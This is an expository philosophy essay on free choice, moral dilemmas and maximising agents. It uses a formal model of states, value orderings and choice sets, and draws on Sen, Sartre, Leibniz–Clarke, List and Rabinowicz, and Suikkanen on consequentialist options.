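# Free Choice, Moral Dilemmas and the Agent That Always Takes the Best Option

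## The model of states, values and choices

On one common view, a free choice is a choice between several things that a person could do. On another, a rational or a good agent does the best of the things it can do. These views are in tension, because always doing what is best seems to leave a person nothing to decide. If the best thing to do is to visit a sick friend on Monday and to finish some overdue work on Tuesday, such a person will do exactly that. An observer who knew each day's options and their merits could predict both actions.

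The puzzle arises in value theory, decision theory, deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and the debate over free will. Its main words, including "best", "dilemma" and "free", do not mean the same thing in all of these fields, and a small formal model helps to keep their meanings fixed. In *The Structure of Values and Norms*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2001) describes formal work in philosophy as a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness: a model simple enough to use will omit something that matters, and a counterexample that exposes the omission is not always a reason to give the model up. The benefit is that formalizing makes tacit assumptions explicit. Informal talk about preferences usually takes for granted that there is a definite set of alternatives. In a formal model that set has to be specified, and much of the puzzle depends on which alternatives it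 includes.

### States and successors

Let S be a set of states, where a state is a way things could be. For each state s, the set R(s) contains the successors of s, which are the states the agent can bring about next. These are the agent's options at s. If s is "at home at seven with the evening free", R(s) might contain "at the cinema", "at a friend's house" and "still at home, with a book". Staying put also leads to a state, so R(s) is never empty.

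*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) similarly starts from a transition system, which is a set of states and the possible moves between them, and marks some moves as promoting or demoting a value. In one example, a robot ranks privacy below good conditions and good conditions below safety, and crossing a road away from the crosswalk demotes safety. The model described here attaches values to states instead of moves, but the difference is smaller than it looks because the description of a state can include how the agent got there. For example, "across the road by the crosswalk" and "across the road after dodging cars" can be separate states, and one may be better than the other. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* describes the same approach in moral theory, where consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can make room for promises by counting the keeping of a promise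 as part of the outcome.

### The value ordering

The value ordering is the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats it as the usual starting point and derives the other relations from it. For any two states x and y:

- x is *better* than y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x.
- x and y *tie*, written x ∼ y, if x ≽ y and y ≽ x. They are exactly equally good.
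- x and y are *incomparable* if neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x.

The ordering may express the agent's own preferences or an objective ranking of how good the states are, and the structure is the same either way.

An ordering is *complete* if, for any two states, at least one is at least as good as the other. Completeness allows ties but rules out incomparable pairs. An ordering is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Philosophers dispute whether real preferences are transitive. The encyclopedia entry gives the standard case of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each neighbouring pair seems to tie, yet someone who dislikes sweet coffee clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The model still assumes transitivity, but it leaves completeness open because much depends on whether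 completeness holds.

Ties and incomparable pairs are easy to confuse, because in both cases neither state is better. If x and y tie, a slight improvement to x makes it better than y, but if they are incomparable, it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

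Incomparability also differs from *incommensurability*, which is the lack of a common unit of measurement. A person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without such a unit. Ruth Chang has proposed that some pairs like Raz's are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls parity. We can't distinguish parity from incomparability using ≽ alone.

### Best options and maximal options

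An option in R(s) is *best* if it is at least as good as every other option in R(s). It is *maximal* if no other option in R(s) is better. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that moral and political philosophers often conflate the two, and illustrates the difference with three options. Options x and y are both better than z, but are incomparable with each other. No option is better than x or y, so both are maximal. But neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is best.

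In Sen's example, terrorists threaten both to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. A man named Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Sen holds that Ashraf may reason as far as reason allows and still neither rank one outcome above the other nor judge them equally bad, while being quite sure that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq. He can then sensibly accept either of the first two outcomes but not the third.

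The table sets this case beside three others with the same options.

| How x, y and z rank | Best | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| x better than y, y better than z | x | x |
| x and y tie, both better than z | x and y | x and y |
| x and y incomparable, both better than z | none | x and y |
| x better than y, y better than z, z better than x | none | none |

A best option is always maximal. If the ordering is complete, a maximal option is also best, because it is comparable with every option and none is better. The last row is a cycle, which transitivity rules out. If the ordering is transitive and there are only finitely many successors, there is always a maximal option, and a best option can be missing only because some options are incomparable, as in the third row. Infinite sets of options can lack a best member for other reasons.

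An agent must still choose when its ordering of the options is incomplete. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses "decisional inescapability" to mean that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. More information or more thought would close some gaps in an ordering, but others, like Ashraf's, remain after the reasoning is finished.

### Two meanings of "moral dilemma"

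The most cited example of a moral dilemma comes from a lecture by Sartre (1946), *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. During the war, a pupil came to him for advice. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. His father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother, who lived alone with her remaining son, had no other consolation. He was certain to help her if he stayed. The Free French served a cause far larger than one person, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or reach England and spend the war filling in forms. Sartre found no moral doctrine that settled the matter and told him, "You are free, therefore choose".

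In the model, s is the student's situation, and two of its successors are "with his mother" and "on the way to England". The case can count as a dilemma in either of two senses.

It is a *dilemma of value* if R(s) has no best option because the leading options are incomparable. On this reading, staying and leaving are each better than anything else the student could do, but neither is at least as good as the other.

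A *conflict of obligations* arises if the student ought to stay and ought to go, can do either, and cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses this sense and adds the condition that neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, who asks for it back while out of his mind. This case fails the condition because the duty to prevent harm plainly outweighs the duty to return what one has borrowed. Peter Vallentyne's *Two types of moral dilemmas* (1989) distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available act is permissible.

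Neither sense implies the other. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, David Brink (1994) accepts that some moral conflicts have no solution but denies that they are dilemmas, because the agent's only duty in them is to do one thing or the other. A student in that position faces incomparable options but violates no obligation whichever he chooses. In Suikkanen's analysis, the options, their ranking, and the rule that turns the ranking into requirements are separate parts of a moral theory, so incomparable options produce conflicting requirements only if the rule makes them do so.

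The reverse case comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration-camp guard makes a mother, Sophie, choose which of her two children will live and says that both will die if she refuses. If the two outcomes are equally good, saving either child is a best option, so there is no dilemma of value. Someone who thinks moral dilemmas exist can still hold that Sophie has a duty to save each child and must fail one of them.

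The claim that an agent never faces a moral dilemma can be about value or about obligation, and an argument that relies on it may succeed on one reading and fail on the other. If the claim is about value, it implies that an agent with finitely many options always has a best one, possibly tied with others. If it is about obligation, it rules out conflicting duties but allows ties and leaves open whether there is a best option.

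On another reading of Sartre's case, one option is better, but the student does not know enough to tell which. Some philosophers think that he ought to enlist if he could be sure of making a difference, and ought to stay if he could be sure of making none. The case is a dilemma of value only if the options would still be incomparable if he knew all the facts.

### Maximising, constraint and free choice

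The last ingredient is the choice set C(s). R(s) contains the successors that the agent can bring about from s, and C(s) contains those that its way of choosing does not exclude. A successor in C(s) need not be morally permitted. C(s) always has at least one member, since the agent must end up in some state.

An agent is *maximising* if, whenever R(s) has a best option, every member of C(s) is a best option. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) uses a similar framework with a different rule, under which the agent filters out actions whose consequences clash with its values and may perform any that are good enough. Even with the same states and values, the two agents would have different choice sets.

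An agent is *unconstrained* if nothing except the ranking of the options keeps a successor out of C(s). The usual constraints are force, ignorance, weakness of will and rules adopted beforehand. A locked door is not a constraint in this sense, because it removes a state from R(s). Someone who can leave a party at ten but follows a private rule of never leaving before midnight is constrained, because leaving at ten is in R(s) and the rule keeps it out of C(s). If an agent is both maximising and unconstrained, C(s) contains all the best options whenever there are any, because the ranking does not distinguish between tied options. If there is no best option, these two definitions do not determine C(s), and doing so requires a further account of how the agent chooses.

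The agent has a *free choice* at s if C(s) has at least two members. This definition leaves open whether the laws of nature determine which member the agent takes, and whether the agent is aware of choosing. It also does not allow for degrees. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a graded measure for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards how much each action is worth. Its "value freedom" is high when the estimated values of the actions are about even and low when one or a few stand out. If two actions have the values 10 and 9.99, value freedom is close to its peak, but a maximising agent's choice set contains only the first action, so it has no free choice.

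### What the model leaves out

Each successor is a definite state that the agent can bring about for certain. Sartre's student could set out for England, but chance would decide whether he fought at the front or was given office work. The model can treat "on the way to England" as a state and rank it, but it has no probabilities for working out how good that state is. It also leaves out other agents, whose choices often determine the outcome of one's own.

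The ordering is also in place before the agent chooses, which Sartre would have objected to. In the same lecture he holds that "we are unable ever to choose the worse" because to choose something is to affirm its value, so his claim only sounds like maximising. The student could not decide by first checking how strongly he loved his mother, because only staying with her would show how strong his love was.

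The model also leaves open whether the value of a state includes what comes after it. Suppose someone has a job interview tomorrow and can spend tonight at a party, worth 5, or at home preparing, worth 3. The party leads only to a rejection, worth 1, and preparing leads only to the job, worth 10. The party is the better next state, but preparing begins the better path, with a total value of 13 against 6. (Adding values in this way requires numbers, not just an ordering.) A maximising agent will therefore go to the party if ≽ ranks next states and stay at home if it ranks whole paths.

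Whether an unconstrained maximiser compares next states or whole paths also affects how many options remain open to it. If the evening at home were worth 5, the two next states would tie, so a maximiser that looks one step ahead would have a free choice. One that ranks whole paths would not, because preparing now would total 15 and going to the party would total 6. If tonight's values stay at 5 for the party and 3 for the evening at home, but the party leads to something worth 6 and the preparation to something worth 8, both paths total 11. Then only the maximiser that ranks whole paths has a free choice.

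## Why an agent that always takes the best option has no free choices

Suppose an agent has finitely many options at every state, and its ordering ranks every pair of them without ties. If the agent is maximising and unconstrained, its choice set C(s) has exactly one member at every state, so the agent never has a free choice in the model's sense. This follows from the definitions, and the proof uses every assumption except that the agent is unconstrained.

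### The derivation

Take any state s and write its successors in a list.

1. R(s) is *non-empty*, so the list has a first option. Call it the leader.
2. Compare the leader with the next option on the list. The ordering is *complete*, so at least one of the two is at least as good as the other. Make that one the leader.
3. Do the same with each remaining option. R(s) is *finite*, so the comparisons end with some option b in the lead.
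4. Every other option gave way to a leader at least as good as itself, and so did every earlier leader. The ordering is *transitive*, so b is at least as good as all the others, which makes it a best option.
5. Suppose another option c were also best. Then b and c would each be at least as good as the other, which is a tie. There are *no ties*, so b is the only best option.
6. The agent is *maximising* and R(s) has a best option, so C(s) contains only best options. C(s) is never empty, so it contains b and nothing else.

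In the free evening example, suppose that a friend's house is better than the cinema and the cinema is better than staying in with a book. If the cinema comes first on the list, the friend's house replaces it as the best option so far and is then compared with the book. The friend's house is still the best, so the agent goes there.

The assumptions are stronger than necessary, because the conclusion follows whenever R(s) has exactly one best member. Steps 1 to 4 show only that there is a best option, and step 5 shows only that there is no second one. If the friend's house is best, the agent goes there even if the cinema and the book tie or are incomparable.

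Letting the agent toss a coin would not help. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains that it is linear in the probabilities with which the agent takes its actions, so there is always an optimal policy without randomness. If the friend's house is worth 10 and the cinema 8, a fair coin between them is worth 9, and any lottery that could send the agent to the cinema is worth less than 10. A lottery would be as good as the friend's house only if the cinema were also worth 10.

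The derivation guarantees that a best option exists, but the agent may be unable to find it. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines a salad bar with 30 ingredients and a customer who can judge one combination per second. There are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, so judging them all would take about 34 years. A quicker rule is to take every ingredient that tastes good by itself, but this combines ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. A customer who follows this rule is not maximising but still has no free choice, because the rule picks out exactly one salad.

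### Informal versions of the argument

The argument closest to this one is the philosopher William Rowe's argument about God in *Can God Be Free?*. Rowe argues that if there is a best world, a God with perfect knowledge and perfect goodness would necessarily create it, and people would have no reason to thank him for doing so. Perfect knowledge and goodness make God a maximiser, and the best world corresponds to b.

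The economist James Buchanan made a similar point about economics in a 1963 address. According to Alain Marciano's essay for Econlib, Buchanan objected that if people are certain of what they want, their choices are "purely mechanical", and a computer or an outside observer could work them out. An introduction to Buchanan's work by Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of someone who is certain that a peach will be more satisfying than a pear.

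Buchanan's version depends on certainty. The derivation does not, since an agent that took the best option every time by luck would still count as maximising. In practice, though, an agent has to know which option is best to take it reliably, so Buchanan's condition is close to a precondition of maximising. He also drew a different conclusion, that economists should study exchange instead of choice, and he did not deny that people make real choices under uncertainty.

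*The concept of free will as an infinite metatheoretic recursion* (2015) makes the need for a unique best option explicit by stating that a free, rational agent's behaviour is completely predictable if there is a single rational option. This raises the problem of how such an agent differs from a robot programmed to choose optimally. In the model of states, the two have the same choice set in every state, so any difference between them must lie in something the model leaves out, such as how they arrive at their choices. Baur (2005), in *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism*, summarises the philosopher Joseph Boyle's view that once a common standard ranks the options, calculation settles the matter and there is nothing left to choose.

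### Four claims that cannot all be true

Assume that no options tie for best, and that a set of options lacks a best member only when its leading options are incomparable. Then the following claims cannot all be true of the same agent:

1. It is maximising.
2. It is unconstrained.
3. It never faces a dilemma.
4. It has free choices.

If "dilemma" means a dilemma of value, an agent that never faces one always has a best option. No other option ties with it, so steps 5 and 6 of the derivation apply and the agent has no free choices.

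If "dilemma" means a conflict of obligations, the four claims are compatible. In an insoluble conflict of the kind Brink describes, the leading options are incomparable, but the agent has no conflicting obligations. The agent still counts as maximising, because a maximising agent is defined as one that takes the best option whenever there is one, and here there is none. If nothing keeps it from either option, it has a free choice. So the argument depends on a premise about value, which does not follow from a theory that only rules out conflicting duties.

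If we drop the claim that the agent maximises, it can take something worse than b when b is available. If C(s) has two members and only b is best, at least one of them is worse than b. The agent therefore gains a free choice only if it might do worse than it could. Even then it may not gain one, as the example of the customer with the quick salad rule shows.

Dropping the claim that there are no dilemmas means accepting that some maximal options are incomparable, as Sartre's student may have found. The agent then has a free choice if it may take any maximal option, but not if it always takes the one that comes first in the alphabet.

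The remaining possibility is to accept that the agent has no free choices, which some philosophers don't see as a loss of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* quotes Richard Swinburne's definition, on which a person is perfectly free if and only if reason alone governs what they do. Evan Fales likewise describes God's freedom as a limiting case, in which the correct choice is completely obvious and neither ignorance nor temptation interferes with it. If reason always favours the best option, an unconstrained maximiser is perfectly free on Swinburne's definition because its choice set has one member. Swinburne and Rowe could therefore agree about everything in the model and still disagree about whether to call the agent free.

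### What "unconstrained" adds

Dropping the claim that the agent is unconstrained does not by itself change the conclusion. If a rule or a weakness kept a maximising agent from the best option, b, the agent would have to take something worse and would no longer be maximising. A constraint that ruled out only worse options would make no difference, since the ranking already excludes them.

A constrained agent could maximise in a weaker sense, by taking the best of the options the constraint leaves. Suppose that, for the party guest whose rule is never to leave before midnight, leaving at ten is worth 8, leaving at midnight 5 and leaving at two 3. The guest leaves at midnight, which is worse than leaving at ten but no freer. If a finite set of options has a complete, transitive ordering without ties, so does any part of that set. Exactly one of the remaining options is therefore best, provided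 the constraint leaves at least one.

A constraint can create or remove a free choice when the full ordering contains ties or incomparable pairs. If leaving at midnight and leaving at two were both worth 5, the guest's rule would create a free choice between them by removing the better option. If leaving at ten and leaving at midnight were both worth 8, a guest without the rule could do either, but a guest with it would have to stay until midnight.

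The assumption that the agent is unconstrained matters for the converse of the result. Without it, a maximising agent might be prevented from taking all but one of the options that tie for best. So where there is a best option, a maximising and unconstrained agent has a free choice exactly when at least two options tie for best.

An agent can be unconstrained in this sense and still act under a threat. In an example from *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, someone on a cliff must raise their left arm or be pushed off. The threat leaves "arm down" in R(s) but makes it far worse, because a fall now follows it. The person on the cliff is therefore an unconstrained maximiser with one best option, like someone who prefers peaches to pears. Most people would call only the person on the cliff unfree, and the size of C(s) does not capture that difference.

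### A tree ten steps deep

Because the result holds at every state, its effects multiply over a sequence of choices. A binary tree in which the agent has two successors at each of ten steps and then stops has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states at which the agent would have to choose between successors. If one successor is better than the other at each of these states, a maximising agent's choice sets leave exactly one path open, which passes through only ten of the 1,023 states.

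An agent that ranks whole paths makes one large comparison instead of ten small ones. If every pair of paths is comparable and no two tie for best, it also has only one path open to it, though this may differ from the path it would take by choosing the best option at each step.

Now suppose that the agent faces a two-way dilemma at exactly three steps of each path it may follow, and may resolve each dilemma either way. Each dilemma doubles the number of open paths, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 1,024 paths remain open, which is less than one per cent.

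There are eight paths wherever the three dilemmas fall, but the position of the dilemmas affects how much the paths differ. If the dilemmas come at the first three steps, the paths have all separated by the fourth, and there are 63 states in which the agent might have to choose. If they come at the last three steps, all eight paths are the same for the first seven steps, and there are only 14 such states.

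Dilemmas that the agent never reaches don't open any more paths to it. If it has a best option at the first step, it never enters the other half of the tree, and all 511 of the choices there could be dilemmas without opening another path. The paths open to the agent may also contain different numbers of dilemmas. If the first step is a dilemma, with two more on every path to the left and none on the right, there are four open paths on the left and one on the right.

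### Whether the agent could take another option

The derivation does not change R(s). At each of the ten steps, the agent can bring about two successors, and b is best only in comparison with the other one. It follows that the agent will take b, but not that b is the only option it can take.

Necessarily, an agent that maximises at s takes b, but it does not follow that the agent could not have taken another option. In the same way, a bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but a particular bachelor could have married and would then not have been a bachelor. An agent that could have failed to maximise could have taken another option. So the argument needs the further premise that the agent, given its options and how it ranks them, could not have failed to maximise.

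List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, build this distinction into a formal model. A history is a path through an agent's possible states, and histories branch wherever the same past has more than one possible future. A separate function picks out the futures the agent endorses, which for a rational agent could be those that maximise expected utility. The branches correspond to R(s) and the endorsed branches roughly to C(s). However, C(s) always has a member, whereas an agent may endorse none of its options, and List and Rabinowicz think Sophie may be in this position.

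An agent at a branching point can always do otherwise, but it can do otherwise *with endorsement* only if it endorses more than one branch. List and Rabinowicz apply this to Martin Luther, who supposedly said at Worms in 1521 that he could not do anything but stand by his views. On their reading, he could have recanted, but he could not have endorsed doing so. They hold that free will requires being able to do otherwise and endorsing what one does, but does not require endorsing an alternative as well. On this view, a maximiser can be free at all ten steps of the tree, even though its choice set has only one member each time.

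This separates the two questions, but it leaves a problem about control. If a maximiser really could take the worse branch, we need to explain why it is not a fluke that it takes the better one. Rabinowicz (2024) later accepts that what he and List said about causation by endorsement in *Two intuitions about free will* does not fully solve this problem.

In God's case, many philosophers accept the premise that takes us from "he will choose only the best" to "he can choose only the best". On the traditional conception that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, God exists necessarily and is by nature perfectly good and rational. If this means that he must create the best world, and there is only one best world, then no other world is possible, a result philosophers call modal collapse. R(s) then has only one member, which is trivially the best because there are no other possible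 worlds to compare it with.

Nelson Pike tried to avoid the stronger conclusion. He held that God is able to do wrong, although God's firm and stable nature gives complete assurance that he never will. The encyclopedia entry objects that complete assurance seems to imply that God does wrong in no possible world. Pike needs there to be worlds in which God does wrong, so his position depends on an assurance that falls short of necessity.

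The same premise could hold for a finite agent. Wes Morriston imagines Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence by chance, without any cause, and whose nature prevents her from ever choosing anything but what reason and morality require. Morriston thinks she is clearly not free, even though nothing outside her made her this way. Another agent might always take the best option but have the ability to do something else. Both agents have the same choice set at every state, so the derivation applies to both, even though only Bonnie is unable to take another option.

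### Free will as a relation of possible decisions

Another formal model defines free will by what an agent can decide to do. Gabbay and Schlechta (2018) developed it in *A Theory of Hierarchical Consequence and Conditionals* for duties that have fallbacks. In one of their examples, a homeowner should have no fence. If that is impossible, perhaps because of a dog, the fence should be less than three feet high. If the dog can jump over it, a taller fence should be white, and if it cannot be white, the neighbours should consent to it.

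The states in this model form layers, and every state in a better layer is better than every state in a worse one. Within a layer, preferences can follow any pattern. For instance, preventing an accident is better than helping its victims, but the ordering may not settle which victim to help first, so the model does not guarantee a single best option. If every layer contained just one state, the ordering would be complete and free of ties, and an agent that took the best state it could decide on would have only one to take.

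Gabbay and Schlechta then add a relation D, where mDm′ means that we can decide to go from m to m′, and call it their definition of "free will". They combine D with the ranking to derive a recommendation. They first grade each state a decision could lead to by the best outcomes still reachable from it. The agent should then bring about a condition if, among its possible decisions, the worst one that satisfies the condition is better than the worst one that does not.

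Suppose the homeowner can decide on no fence, a low fence or a tall white one, and each decision leads directly to its outcome. The decision to have no fence belongs to the best layer, and the worst decision that involves a fence belongs to the third, so the homeowner should have no fence. But D still contains all three decisions. D corresponds to R(s), while the free choices in the derivation depend on C(s). By Gabbay and Schlechta's definition, a maximiser in the ten-step tree has free will at every step, because it can decide to go either way.

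The two models also differ on what is best when some options are out of reach. Gabbay and Schlechta treat norms as universal, so they first find the best states in a layer and then check whether any of those are reachable. Suppose a wooden fence is the best kind of low fence, but the homeowner can build a low fence only out of wire and cannot go without a fence. Their rule then skips the whole layer of low fences and moves on to the tall white one. A maximiser would build the low wire fence, because it looks for the best of the options it has.

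The options an agent can reach can also change. In another of the paper's examples, a couple want a child but cannot afford one until the woman's mother offers to pay off their mortgage. In the model of states, the offer adds an option to R(s). If waiting was the best option before and having a child is the best now, C(s) changes from waiting to having a child. The couple can do more than before, but as maximisers they still have no free choice.

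## Equally good options and cases with no best option

The proof that a maximiser has no free choices assumes that no two options tie for best and that the agent has finitely many options. It fails if either assumption is false. Neither case involves a dilemma of value, because the ordering can still rank every pair of options.

### Ties and Buridan's ass

Suppose the cinema and the friend's house are both worth 10 and an evening at home with a book is worth 6. R(s) then has two best options. An unconstrained maximiser may take either, so it has a free choice. Over a sequence of choices, ties give the agent more than one path it may take, as dilemmas do.

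Ties need not paralyse a rational agent, although philosophers have traditionally worried that they would. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay, has no reason to prefer either, and starves. But staying put is a third option, and it is worse than going to either bale, so a maximising donkey would eat. It has a good reason to go to one of the bales, and lacks only a reason to choose the left one over the right.

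The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that God, at least, would need a reason to choose between equally good options. He argued about this in 1716 with Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher who defended Newton's views. Leibniz wrote in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* that there is no basis for choosing between absolutely indifferent things, and that if two things are equally good and cannot exist together, God will produce neither. Clarke objected in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply* that this treats an agent like a balance, which cannot move when the weights are equal. He thought God might have very good reasons to create two equal cubes of matter, even though it makes no difference which is behind the other. Leibniz answered in his fifth paper (online at The Newton Project) that motives are the mind's own dispositions to act, not weights that push it from outside.

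Clarke's position is stronger if God is a maximiser. If two cubes in either arrangement are better than none, a God who produced neither arrangement would not be maximising. Leibniz could avoid this conclusion only by denying that such ties arise. He held that no two things in nature are exactly alike, and told of a gentleman who searched the garden at Herrenhausen for two identical leaves without finding any. But options can differ and still be equally good, like the cinema and the friend's house.

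The theologian Jonathan Edwards raised a different problem, in a text from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library. He thought that choosing one thing over another already means preferring it, and so valuing it more. If so, nobody can choose between options that they value equally. The model avoids this problem because the ordering is in place before the agent acts. A shopper who takes the left-hand of two identical cans need not think it better, and would have taken the other if it had been a penny cheaper.

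### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection *picking* in "Picking and Choosing", published in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1978). People *choose* when they decide for reasons, and *pick* when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking is a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. She thinks that picking is very common, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose every time.

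In these terms, a maximiser with a complete ordering and finitely many options never *chooses* between options that are open to it. If one option is best, the agent has a reason to take it, but no other option is in its choice set. If several tie for best, they are all in the choice set, but the agent has no reason to take one over another and can only pick. *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit 2007) makes a related point about rational choice theory, that if the aim is to maximise some value, no choice is difficult in principle, although the calculation may be difficult. Once the calculation has shown a tie, the agent has nothing left to think about.

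The freedom to pick between tied options may not be worth having, since an agent loses nothing by letting a coin toss decide. Some philosophers of religion have dismissed this freedom in God's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on divine freedom quotes David Mason, who compares it to "the toss of a coin or sheer capriciousness", and Edward Wierenga, who objects that it would make God free only when it does not matter what he does. Thomas Senor calls it superficial, at least when the options are duplicates or differ only trivially.

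Senor's qualification is important because tied options can differ a great deal. Two job offers in different cities might be equally good, yet choosing between them settles where someone will live and whom they will meet. If Sophie's two options tie, her choice still matters enormously to each of her children. Wierenga's complaint is therefore true only of the total value of the outcome. A tie can give an agent real power over what happens, but the agent can't choose on the basis of which option is better. People who value freedom because it lets them shape their lives have some reason to want that power, but those who value acting on good reasons gain nothing from a tie.

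Some philosophers in the encyclopedia entry try to fill this gap with God's brute preferences or personality. They have incomparable worlds in mind. The idea could also apply to ties, but it faces a difficulty there. If following a preference makes the outcome even slightly better, the options were not tied once we count everything. If it does not, the preference may explain what the agent picks, but the agent gains nothing by following it.

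### Too few permissible options

If only ties give an agent more than one permissible option, a morality that requires people to maximise may be too restrictive. Suikkanen, in *Consequentialist Options*, discusses this objection to act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would have better consequences. Jill, for example, has just had breakfast and could go back to bed, watch television, prepare for the coming week, visit her elderly parents or help at a homeless shelter. Most people think she may do any of these. Act-consequentialism permits more than one of them only if they tie for best, and such different activities are unlikely to produce exactly the same amount of good.

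The complaint is about Jill's freedom, not about how much morality asks of her. A theory that required everyone to stay in bed would ask little of people but leave them no freedom. A theory that required people to help others, but let them choose among infinitely many ways of doing so, would leave them plenty of freedom and could still take over their lives.

Some consequentialists reply that the intuition is wrong. They hold that Jill must do the best thing, but may not deserve blame if she does something else. Others change the rule that connects value to permission. Rule-consequentialists, for instance, judge acts by the set of moral rules that would have the best consequences if people generally adopted it, and those rules might allow many acts that are not the best. Samuel Scheffler's hybrid view always permits the best act, but also permits a somewhat worse one if the best act would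 require a great sacrifice from the agent. Satisficing theories permit any act that is good enough.

Other replies change the theory of value. If many outcomes are incomparable, or only roughly comparable, many acts will have no better alternative. Suikkanen thinks this cannot account for every permission. Ann and her friend Ben are choosing between two programmes and don't mind which they watch. They would in fact get twelve units of pleasure from *The Wire* and nine from *Breaking Bad*, and nothing else differs. Amounts of a single good are surely comparable, so *The Wire* is better, but watching *Breaking Bad* still seems permissible.

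The same example is a problem for Douglas Portmore's proposal, which ranks acts both by moral value and by value all things considered. On his view, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings. Someone may therefore rescue a child from a burning building, which is morally better, or stay out of danger, which may be better all things considered. But *The Wire* ranks higher on both, so the proposal implies that choosing the alternative is impermissible. Portmore later solved the problem by distinguishing reasons that can morally require an act from reasons that cannot. Suikkanen accepts that this gives the right verdicts, but objects that it takes the idea of a requirement for granted instead of explaining it in terms of value.

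Suikkanen's own solution gives value to the freedom to choose among permissible options. People enjoy having a choice, and may learn from it whether they are brave or cowardly. A choice can also be part of something valuable. For example, a poem expresses what the poet thinks and feels because the poet chose the words, and the same words from a random generator would be worth less. Letting people choose recognises their ability to make decisions for themselves.

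To find out what Jill may do, we rank her options by how good each would be if she were required to take it, and start by permitting only the best. We then add the next option if taking it from the enlarged set would be at least as good as taking the worst permissible option from the smaller set. Suikkanen illustrates this with the following values, which omit some options between visiting her parents and staying in bed.

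| Jill's option | Value if required | Value if chosen from this and all higher options |
|---|---|---|
| Charity work | 200 | 200 |
| Going to Paris | 150 | 210 |
| Visiting her parents | 100 | 215 |
| Staying in bed | 20 | 240 |
| Ignoring Joe's call | −30 | 100 |

Jill may go to Paris because 210 is more than the 200 she would produce if she had to do charity work. She may visit her parents because 215 is more than 210. Repeating this comparison eventually permits her to stay in bed too, but not to ignore her friend Joe's call, because 100 is less than 240.

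Suikkanen says he picked these numbers to give the intuitive result. With them, the value of having a choice grows quickly, from 60 for Paris to 115 for the visit and 220 for staying in bed. He admits that extra options must eventually add less and less, and that this might happen too soon for his purposes. The method also compares Jill's situation with otherwise identical ones in which she has fewer permissions. If moral truths are necessary, those situations are impossible. Suikkanen answers that we can still imagine and evaluate them, much as we can understand what it would be like for a moral view we reject to be true.

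A consequentialist can adjust the value of choice to reproduce any set of permissions that seems right. This saves consequentialism as a general approach, but the dispute then becomes whether those values are plausible. It also doesn't give a maximiser any more free choices. Suppose the freedom to choose from the whole list, down to staying in bed, adds 220 to both charity work and staying in bed, making them worth 420 and 240. A maximising Jill has many permissible options, but she does the charity work every time.

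### Options without end

Suppose someone can name any whole number, starting from 1, and will get that many extra days of good health. More days are always better. The ordering ranks every pair of options, is transitive and has no ties, but there is no best option, because whoever names n could have named n + 1. There is no maximal option either, which makes this case different from a choice between incomparable careers. The derivation in the previous section fails at step 3, where the agent compares the leader with each remaining option, because the comparisons never end.

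An infinite set of options can have a best member. If the options are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first is the best. Even when there is no best option, the loss from choosing one can be negligible. If the options are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, an agent that takes the one worth 99/100 misses out on less than 1/100. If they are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, the possible loss has no limit. However large a number the agent picks, finitely many options are worse and infinitely many are better.

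Because there is no best option to take, even someone who names 1 counts as maximising, so the advice to maximise is empty. A stricter rule, never to take an option when a better one is available, would be impossible to follow, because it excludes every number and the agent has to end up in some state.

Putting off the decision can make things worse. Suppose the offer starts at one day and rises by a day every minute until the person accepts it. Waiting one more minute and then accepting is always better than accepting now, so someone who makes that comparison every minute will never accept.

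A lottery can have a higher expected value than any number of days the person could name. Suppose it gives 2 days with probability 1/2, 4 days with probability 1/4, 8 days with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. But the actual prize is always finite, and the person could have named a larger number. This lottery is not the best option either, because another lottery could add a day to every prize.

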